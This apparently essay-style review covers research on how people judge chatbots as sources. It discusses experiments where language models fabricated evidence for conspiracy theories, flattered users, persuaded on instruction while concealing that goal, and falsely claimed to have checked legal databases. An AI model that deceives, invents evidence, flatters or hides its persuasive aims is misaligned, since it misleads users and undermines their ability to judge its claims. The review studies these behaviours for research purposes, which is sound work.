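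The result seemed to show that people respond to evidence, and the researchers concluded that many believers can change their minds if they see "sufficiently compelling evidence". Later experiments fitted this reading. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to the information behind their claims. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the effect also appeared when people thought the chatbot was human.

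In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 study, which it had published. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described them, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The problems do not seem to affect the main finding. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, in which the primary analyses cover 2,044 believers and the reduction in belief is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

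The larger problem with these studies is that the chatbot always argued for the truth. People who believe any detailed, confident argument would have changed their minds too. To tell whether people were responding to good evidence or just to persuasive presentation, researchers also needed a chatbot that argued for falsehoods.

### The same conversation in both directions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated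 fact-check later classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always misleading the participant.

Study 1 used a model without safeguards. Its 1,092 participants' belief in the conspiracy theories averaged about 55 at the start. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, and the difference between the sizes of these changes was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, but because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the side the chatbot argued probably caused the gap of nearly 26 points between the two groups.

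Participants also had a higher opinion of the misleading chatbot. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. They found it more collaborative and about equally unbiased. Trust in AI in general rose in both groups, but more in the misled group. One possible reason is that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the misleading chatbot confirmed their judgment while the debunking one challenged it.

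Accurate arguments produced large changes in belief more often than misleading ones, which the averages don't show. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Misleading arguments more often persuaded people that a theory might be partly true, while accurate ones led more people to abandon a theory almost entirely.

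The researchers then told everyone in the misled group that the chatbot might have used fabricated information and had a second chatbot rebut the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

Study 2 used a model with its ordinary safeguards, which made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points in one group and fell by 12.9 in the other. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's certainty rose to 99% after the chatbot supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

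In Study 3, the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 10.98 points, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.55. This was partly because the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as in Study 2.

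Study 4 used four newer models from different companies, each with its usual safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three mostly complied with the researchers' instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth had much more effective safeguards. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and it lowered belief across that whole group by 14 points. Safeguards can therefore prevent a chatbot from misleading people in this way, but users can't assume that their chatbot has effective ones.

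### Arguments that depend on the speaker's word

These results look very different from those of Trouche and colleagues, who found that nobody with the right answer to a logic problem gave it up after reading an argument for a wrong one. The difference is probably in what readers can check. The bat-and-ball problem contains all the information they need to follow an argument about it and see whether it works.

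Suppose a fire destroys a town's records office, and a chatbot argues that somebody started it deliberately. It says that the sprinklers had been off since that morning, that the mayor's files were the only ones without copies, and that the fire chief resigned within the week. If all this is true, arson is more likely. A listener who is good at judging arguments will see that, though a less skilled one may not. But neither knows whether the sprinklers were off. They have only the chatbot's word for it, as they would if it had just told them that the fire was arson.

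When a listener cannot check an argument's premises, the argument works as testimony, and the difference Grice saw between giving an argument and asking to be trusted mostly disappears. The listener still judges whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but he has to trust the speaker that the premises are true. Goldman similarly argues in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation* that an honest speaker may be justified in believing her premises and conclusion without her argument passing that justification on to everyone who hears it.

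This also affects when a listener may reasonably consider who is speaking. Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is often a fallacy. *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a textbook chapter, explains that an arguer's credibility matters when we depend on her authority or testimony to decide whether to accept her premises. So in the fire example, a listener who asks whether the chatbot is reliable is questioning the weakest part of the argument.

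Participants in the conspiracy experiments had little chance to check the claims they read. In Study 1, a typical conversation lasted about five minutes and contained about 13 specific factual claims relevant to the theory. The model without safeguards wrote about 820 words per conversation and the newer models about 2,580, while participants wrote about 120. When the model without safeguards argued for a theory, 26.5% of its supporting claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues think that true and false claims persuade in the same way because people cannot verify them during a conversation.

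Checking each claim would not have been enough to protect people either. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a chatbot arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. Like the investigator funded by a drug company, a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to report. It might report that the fire chief resigned within the week but omit that he had announced his retirement in the spring.

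### More claims, less accuracy

Arguments for and against conspiracy theories may both persuade by supplying a great deal of apparent evidence. The largest test of this idea is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. The researchers gave the models different persuasion strategies and used software, which they validated against professional fact-checkers, to count and rate 466,769 factual claims.

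An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from research on persuasion, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, moved opinions less than the simple instruction. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

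The researchers did not directly vary the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations might have made them persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers stronger evidence. When the experimenters limited how much a model could write, it was no more persuasive than expert human persuaders. The number of factual claims accounted for much of the advantage it otherwise had, and helped explain why some of the humans were more persuasive than others.

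In the British experiments, 81% of the claims scored above the midpoint of the accuracy scale. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, one of the most persuasive models made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The evidence suggests that the models' falsehoods were mainly a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason they persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive either, once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The three models that promoted conspiracy theories in Study 4 fit this pattern, though three models are a very small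 sample. The model that raised belief most had the smallest share of false claims (41%), and the one that raised it least had the largest (89%).

The instruction to be truthful made arguments for conspiracy theories much less effective, probably because of the subject. On most political questions, both sides have plenty of true facts to cite, so a model gains little by making things up. Far fewer true facts support the claim that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's behaviour. Being accurate therefore weakens a speaker's argument most when few true facts support it, and listeners benefit from this only if something makes the speaker be accurate.

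An ideal listener would not be very impressed by the number of facts a chatbot can list. A chatbot has many facts to choose from, like a sender with fifty balls in the urn game that Farina and colleagues studied. It can produce ten facts in favour of nearly any position, so a list of ten is weak evidence that the position is true. The students who played the urn game discounted the evidence too little even though they knew how many balls the sender had. People who talk to a chatbot don't know how many facts it had to choose from, so they may well discount its evidence even less.

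### When the chatbot agrees

Coherence checking depends on noticing a conflict between an argument and what one already believes, and a chatbot that agrees with someone creates no such conflict. Suppose the man with the kitchen wall had begun by saying he was sure it held up the floor. An agreeable chatbot might have replied that he was wise to be careful, since walls in that position often carry a load. He would have found nothing to question in this reply, whether or not it was true of his house.

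Researchers call chatbots' tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to rate answers they agree with more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In its experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to resolve it. They still trusted and preferred such models.

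People also seem to watch for bias mainly when they disagree. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* describes three experiments with 3,285 people. Agreeable chatbots made participants' political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their views did the opposite. The agreeable chatbots did this by presenting one-sided facts, yet participants considered them unbiased and the chatbots that disagreed with them highly biased.

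In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show how a chatbot's agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose good restaurants get favourable reviews 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. A user who has no idea whether a restaurant is good guesses that it is, and asks a chatbot for a review. If the chatbot picks a review at random, a favourable one should raise his confidence from 50% to 80%. If it instead picks a review typical of the kind of restaurant he guessed, the review will probably support his guess, whether or not the guess is right. If he does not know how the review was chosen, he will still become 80% confident that it is right. Among many users who guess at random, half will end up 80% confident that the restaurant is good and half that it is bad. Their average confidence that it is good is still 50%,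 so as a group they have learned nothing. If a user keeps asking and the chatbot keeps supporting his first guess, he will become almost certain of it.

The researchers tested this with a version of another Peter Wason puzzle. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which was that all three had to be even. Participants guessed, saw another set of three numbers from a chatbot, and guessed again, for three rounds in all. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the chatbot then shows 8, 10 and 12, they have no reason to reconsider.

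Of the participants who used a chatbot with no special instructions about which numbers to show, 5.9% found the rule, and the group's confidence in their guesses rose by an average of 5.4 points. Of those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and the group's confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points. The random numbers kept contradicting people's guesses, which lowered their confidence but gave them a chance to correct their mistakes. People in the random group were also the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected the size of the difference in confidence. The puzzle also had little at stake for participants.

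Ordinary chatbots don't always have this effect. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with an ordinary chatbot made people less certain of the option they already leaned towards, while conversations with a more sycophantic version did not.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking at length with a chatbot. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make something up. The user starts undecided,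 assumes the chatbot is impartial, and updates his belief correctly given that assumption.

Users almost never became 99% sure of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it was always sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence made this less common but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped more, though a moderately sycophantic chatbot still misled warned users more often than an impartial one did. Warned users easily recognised an extremely sycophantic chatbot and stopped relying on it. When the researchers combined the two precautions, warned users found it harder to detect carefully selected truths than invented evidence.

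Chandra and colleagues conclude that we should not blame such episodes on "insufficient epistemic vigilance", since ideal reasoners are vulnerable too, but this is too strong. The unwarned user in their simulation reasons perfectly about the evidence but does no source monitoring, because he never asks whether the chatbot is choosing the evidence to please him. The warned user does ask this, and he is misled far less often. This is expected, because an ideal reasoner with an accurate picture of the chatbot will be right 99% of the time when he is 99% sure, averaged over all the situations he thought possible. The simulations do show that good reasoning cannot make up for a wrong idea of the source, and that some risk remains even for a vigilant user who talks only to the chatbot.

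### Gullibility or reasonable updating

People who came to believe a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot may have been gullible, meaning that they would have believed almost anything it told them. Or they may have responded reasonably to evidence they could not have known was false.

The size of the change counts against extreme gullibility. Anyone who took a dozen supporting facts at face value should have ended up almost certain, but belief in Study 1 rose only from about 55 to about 69. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest chatbot could find a case this strong for 80% of true theories but only 5% of false ones, while a dishonest chatbot would produce one for any theory. A listener who starts at 55% should rise to 95% if he is sure the chatbot is honest, but only to 68% if he thinks it equally likely to be honest or dishonest. The average participant moved about as far as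 the listener who was unsure of the chatbot's honesty. But the same average could also come from a few people who believed everything and many who believed very little.

The content of the arguments also mattered. Conversations in Study 3 contained nearly as many checkable claims as those in Study 2 (12.0 on average, against 12.6), yet the case for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive. Even when the model complied, people presumably noticed that the accurate claims supported the theory less well, whereas gullible listeners would have had no reason to respond differently.

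The corrections are harder to interpret. A reasonable person would abandon a belief on learning that the evidence for it was false, but so would a gullible person who believes whoever spoke last. Belief also fell below its starting level. People may have reasonably inferred that a theory whose advocate has to invent evidence probably has no real evidence, or they may have been persuaded by the second chatbot's additional arguments.

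Participants seem to have been more careful about posting in favour of a conspiracy theory than about posting against one. In Study 4, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against it, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for it from one of the three models that mostly complied, the share who would post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Participants may have privately doubted what they had heard, but they may also have worried about their reputations. The difference was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction, which gives some support to the second explanation.

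The evidence suggests that people were worse at judging the source. They rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, and they trusted AI more after it had misled them. People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade, both towards the truth and away from it, so their trust did not help them tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade overall.

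The best explanation of the results is that people updated fairly reasonably on what they heard, but could not tell which of it was true. This still leaves them very vulnerable, because a chatbot can give false evidence to a reasonable person as easily as to a gullible one. If they had refused to listen to any chatbot, they would have avoided the false beliefs but also missed the accurate evidence that led others to give up a conspiracy theory. They would have been better off with a way to check the chatbot's claims. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research at Penn State University in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was wrong. Tools for verifying its claims helped them become more sceptical.

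## Telling people that the speaker is an AI, or what it is trying to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots, or other AI systems meant to deal directly with people, to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. This gives people some help in judging a chatbot as a source, but the duty doesn't cover what its operator wants from the conversation. In the week before the duty took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether either piece of information makes people harder to persuade (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

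### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave each of 1,500 UK adults one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the proposal, and rated their support again. The conversation supposedly came from a campaign promoting the policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the proposals and the chatbot's instructions from the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing proposals on which people had been fairly easy to persuade and the most persuasive instructions. The instructions told the chatbot to rely on facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

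A control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first spent at least ten seconds on a card that carried the EU's official "AI generated" badge and explained that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about a participant's group, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

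| What participants saw | Average rise in support (points) | Openly disagreed in the chat | Said they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 | 7.1% | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% | 99% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% | 99% |

The AI label made practically no difference. After the researchers adjusted for participants' starting opinions, the first two groups differed by less than a tenth of a point, and the data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But they learned very little from it, because nearly everyone in the control group also knew that they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the control group even remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

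Disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions cut its persuasive effect roughly in half, and the estimated effect of disclosure was in the same direction for all 60 proposals. People who saw the full disclosure reported more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws or disputing points in their heads, than people who saw only the label (a difference of about 0.5 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more manipulated (by about 0.6), considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They did not lose interest in the conversation, and wrote slightly more messages than the control group. Anger stayed low in all three groups, which is some evidence that reactance (resistance that comes from resenting the pressure) was not the main explanation.

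Members of the control group also noticed an attempt to influence them. They rated how far they had noticed one at about 4.6 out of 7 on average, and the full disclosure raised this to only about 5.2. People may have reacted less to learning that the chatbot was meant to persuade them than to learning that it had been instructed to hide this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot separate these effects because they disclosed the intent, the method and the concealment together. They add that the effect might fade as people get used to such warnings. But a fifth of the third group did not remember the disclosure, and the researchers estimate that it lowered persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

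The experiment did not vary whether the chatbot's arguments were sound. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate, with little difference between the groups, so people who resisted were mostly resisting true statements, though ones chosen to favour one side. They gave the chatbot's case less weight once they knew its purpose, as they should under the formal model of motivated speakers, but the experiment does not show that they became better at telling a good case from a bad one, or that half was the right amount to discount.

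### When a label matters

If labels fail only because people already know that they are talking to an AI, they should work better on text whose author is unclear. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing. In this last group, only 31% thought that an AI had written the message, while 39% thought that a person had.

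The labels therefore gave many readers new information, and the great majority believed them. Yet the messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the three groups. The AI label may have reduced persuasion slightly, by too little for the experiment to detect. The estimated reduction was one point compared with the human label, with a plausible range from 2.9 points lower to 0.8 higher. Gallegos and colleagues had also deliberately chosen policies on which few people have firm opinions.

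Labels did not significantly change how persuasive arguments were about conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs either. The 955 participants in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* talked to the same chatbot, but the researchers introduced it to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. However, the test was weakened because only 45% of the people told they were talking to an expert clearly described a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 experiments that also found AI and human communicators about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour.

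These results could mean that people ignore who is speaking, or that they consider the source and conclude that an expert AI is about as likely as a human expert to have its facts right. In the second case, learning that an AI wrote the message gives them no reason to trust it less.

Labels do reduce belief when AI authorship undermines the evidence. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling a post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's implied claims by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because someone had to be there to take it. Learning that the image is AI-generated removes that evidence, whereas learning that an AI wrote down a statistic about floods doesn't change whether the statistic is true.

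Labels may also matter more when people associate AI with bias. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 discuss them with a chatbot. Belief fell by about 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected an AI to seem more neutral, but participants considered it less neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake and may have become warier of chatbots in recent years.

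The size of this difference is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human, which removed suspicious participants from only one of the two groups. Those people initially held their beliefs roughly as strongly as the other participants did, but they may still have been harder to persuade.

### How competent is it?

Source monitoring is harder with a chatbot because the usual signs of competence are unreliable. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus considers five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online, and argues that all of them work badly for chatbots.

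People trust established authorities, but Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be one because it has a model of how people write but no independent model of the world. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

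People also judge what they read by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a chatbot can write like one whether or not the physics is right. Checking whether the content is plausible helps a little more. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it answered that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject that answer without knowing any philosophy, because two of the names don't match. But a reader can't accept an answer merely because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot may state a guess in the same way as a fact.

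A more careful reader might test a source on questions he can already answer, which Magnus calls calibration. This works with a human expert because it would be an odd coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where his did. ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science. It then produced several paragraphs, often terrible, on how inductive risk related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a name that only a handful of papers use. When he asked about the thesis without first discussing inductive risk, it replied that it had no information. Trusting it on the thesis because of its earlier answers would have misled him.

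The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one repeatedly, adds little. Someone who will consult other kinds of source anyway has less need of the chatbot.

Part of this argument is out of date, because Magnus took his examples from ChatGPT 3.5 and chatbots have since become much more accurate. Instructions to use many facts lowered the accuracy of one of Hackenburg and colleagues' models to 62%, but the newer model used by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reached 95.7% under the same instructions. Both teams checked accuracy the same way, though a year apart. A source that is right this often can earn a good record, regardless of what it represents about the world.

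Magnus's other objection is more durable. We can learn little about one chatbot from another's record, and companies keep changing their models. Accuracy also depends on the topic and on how the user words the question. Even in the 2026 experiment, it ranged from 83.5% to 99.3% depending on the policy. Human competence is uneven too, but we can often guess its limits. For example, we can infer from a cardiologist's training that she probably knows more about hearts than about tax. It is harder to guess where a chatbot will go wrong. If a chatbot gave the man with the kitchen wall excellent advice on paint, he would still have little evidence that it understood load-bearing walls.

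People seem to judge chatbots roughly by topic. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, asked 102 Colombian students to imagine 30 situations and show on a slider whether they would rather consult an AI or a person. The students preferred the AI for factual questions and people for social ones. The researchers fitted a model in which a person accumulates considerations for each option until there are enough to decide. The results suggested that the students began almost neutral, moved quickly towards the AI on factual questions, and moved more slowly towards people on social ones.

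The researchers interpret the quick choices as a sign of low vigilance, but choosing quickly could also be sensible. Someone who wants to know what year the light bulb was invented hardly needs to deliberate before asking a chatbot instead of a friend. The students also received no answers, so the experiment could not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

The same researchers found a less sensible pattern in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, where students who trusted people less were more likely to choose an AI. The 55 students chose between an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Adults were the most popular choice overall (35%), followed by the AI (28%), but in a cluster of nine situations the AI received 73.8% of the choices. The evidence for this "deferred trust" is thin. The models that predicted who would choose the AI in three situations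 scored between 0.54 and 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If people do choose this way, they are making a mistake about competence, because someone's unreliability is a good reason to stop asking that person but doesn't show that a chatbot knows better.

### Whose motives?

None of the methods Magnus discusses involves asking what the speaker stands to gain. He argues that sincerity requires beliefs, which chatbots lack in the usual sense, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are sincere. But somebody usually wants something from the conversation, even if the chatbot doesn't. Its developer may want users to enjoy the answers and come back, whoever deployed it may want votes or sales, and a user may have it write messages to persuade someone else. The same paragraph about a kitchen wall might come from a general-purpose chatbot, a demolition firm's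 website or a neighbour who had a chatbot write it, and a reader couldn't tell which from the wording.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that chatbots may get past people's vigilance through genuine features such as fluency and helpfulness. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently has probably thought about it. One who gives patient, friendly help has spent time on it, and may be embarrassed if the advice turns out to be bad. These features are informative in a person because they take effort or put the speaker's reputation at risk. A chatbot produces them with almost no effort and has no personal reputation to lose. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because they are real but do not indicate what they would in a person.

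People already discount some claims that are easy to make, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best on the market. Maynard thinks they can do so because it is obvious that the claim is easy to make and that the advertiser wants a sale. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the user's own question, and usually comes with no visible motive. If people stay vigilant by looking for reasons to doubt, they may find none and accept the answer. Maynard compares this to a virus that the immune system does not recognise. Users may also ask the chatbot whether an argument is any good instead of evaluating it themselves. He speculates that sophisticated users are more vulnerable than others, because they use chatbots more and are confident that they would notice a problem.

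Maynard acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis directly, but he expects people to become more vigilant if they are warned that a chatbot may be trying to mislead them. The disclosure experiment supports a similar claim. In the third group, where people could see the chatbot's purpose, it was only half as persuasive as in the other groups, though it was just as fluent and helpful. Labelling the chatbot as an AI without revealing its purpose had no such effect.

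The result also limits what the hypothesis can explain. If a few lines on a card can make people argue back, their vigilance was already working and they lacked information. They seem to have responded much as they would to a salesman after learning about his commission, whereas the immune-system comparison suggests that they would not know how to respond to such a speaker at all. But Maynard is mainly concerned with chatbots designed to be helpful, and this one was instructed to persuade. When a helpful chatbot makes an honest mistake, there may be no hidden purpose to disclose, and the experiment does not show what would make users more careful in that case.

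The experiments with labels do not show whether readers discount a machine's fluency. If readers treated fluency as a sign of knowledge in a person but ignored it in a machine, an AI label should have made messages less persuasive, and in most of the experiments it did not. Readers may have failed to discount the machine's fluency, as Maynard would expect, or fluency may have mattered little in either case because the facts in the messages persuaded them. Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the facts the same and making the writing less polished. Maynard suggests a similar test in which a chatbot hesitates and hedges.

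### When people are wrong about the motive

People respond to a motive once somebody points it out, so they can also respond to a motive that doesn't exist. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the opposing political party. A stronger version added true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

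Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less, and with the milder one by 0.93. Both warnings reduced persuasion more than a general caution that AI systems may be biased. People who saw the stronger warning argued more, as in the British experiment, and wrote longer messages. There was little sign that they had simply dismissed what the chatbot said.

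In this case, vigilance probably made people less accurate, because it made them less willing to let a chatbot correct their misconceptions. Democrats had also read that ChatGPT leaned right, and Republicans that it leaned left. It can hardly lean both ways overall, so at least one group was allowing for a bias that the chatbot did not have. People who saw the stronger warning still changed their minds almost three-quarters as much as those who saw none.

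Accurate information about a motive often has to come from the people who have it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using EU rules on political advertising as a model. These rules require advertisements to name their sponsors, but do not cover chatbots. They add that a disclosure can itself mislead, so it should be legally binding and open to audit. Otherwise, a campaign that admitted what it was doing would lose half its influence, and a dishonest one would avoid that loss by saying nothing. If users came to expect such notices, they might even take a missing one as a sign that nobody was trying to persuade them.

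However, an honest disclosure can give a listener more information about a chatbot's purpose than he could normally get about a person's. Participants in the British experiment could read the chatbot's instructions word for word before the conversation began, whereas employers don't give customers a copy of a salesman's instructions.

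## Refusing an AI's argument that one cannot answer

Knowing what a chatbot is for does not always help a person answer its arguments. Suppose Marta has saved £40,000 and plans to put all of it into a restaurant her friend Dev is about to open. She describes the plan to an AI assistant, which argues against it. Based on the rent, the number of tables and how similar restaurants nearby have fared, it estimates a 60% chance that the restaurant will close within five years and she will lose everything. If the restaurant survives, her share should be worth about £70,000, so on average she can expect to get back £28,000 (0.4 × £70,000), £12,000 less than she puts in. A five-year savings bond would turn her £40,000 into £44,000 at almost no risk. The assistant adds that helping a friend isn't worth such a loss, and concludes that she should buy the bond.

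Marta goes over the argument for a week. Every step looks right to her and she cannot think of a reply, but she still intends to invest.

She might do this for any of several reasons. Perhaps a bank runs the assistant and sells the bond. Perhaps nobody gains from her choice, but fluent arguments about money have misled her before. One persuaded her to buy a timeshare flat that she couldn't resell, and another to join a pension fund whose fees used up the gains. Or perhaps she has made up her mind, and nothing anyone said would change it.

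The bank's interest and Marta's record are higher-order reasons, because they bear on how far she should trust the argument and not on whether the restaurant will survive. If she refuses because of either, she is responding to a reason. She would presumably have given the argument more weight if an independent adviser had made it or if such arguments had served her well in the past.

If she has already made up her mind, she lacks receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, about this decision. She would see no reason to hold back even if Dev's accounts showed that he already owed £80,000. She might still mention the bank's interest when asked why she is ignoring the argument, but if she would have ignored an independent adviser just as firmly, that interest is not her real reason.

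### Discounting a biased arguer

Marta can have reason to doubt a motivated speaker's conclusion even if she finds no flaw in the argument for it. Fantl is inclined to agree in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, though he admits he has no decisive argument for this view.

A listener has a stronger case for discounting an argument if he expected it to be one-sided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes an auditor who foresees being given a biased list of facts. He ignores the list when it arrives, and can justify this by what he already knew about its source. Marta could do the same if she had good evidence that the bank's assistant steers everyone towards bonds.

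Fantl attaches a condition, however. You might discount an argument that smoking is harmless if you know that a cigarette company is paying the people it convinces, so long as you know that you aren't under similar pressure in the other direction. Marta can't be sure of that, because she is fond of Dev, she may already have promised him the money, and he wants it at least as much as the bank does. If the bank's interest lowers her trust in the assistant, Dev's should lower her trust in his business plan. Once she has discounted both, she has little idea how likely the restaurant is to survive. So the bank's interest can justify her in not accepting the assistant's argument, but not in feeling confident about the restaurant.

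### Distrusting one's own judgment of arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend wanted employees who would accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if they disliked it. Alexander came to think that doing so would be a terrible habit for most people.

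He had learned this from books of pseudohistory. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, the case seemed obviously correct. So did the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians. Several were just as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded.

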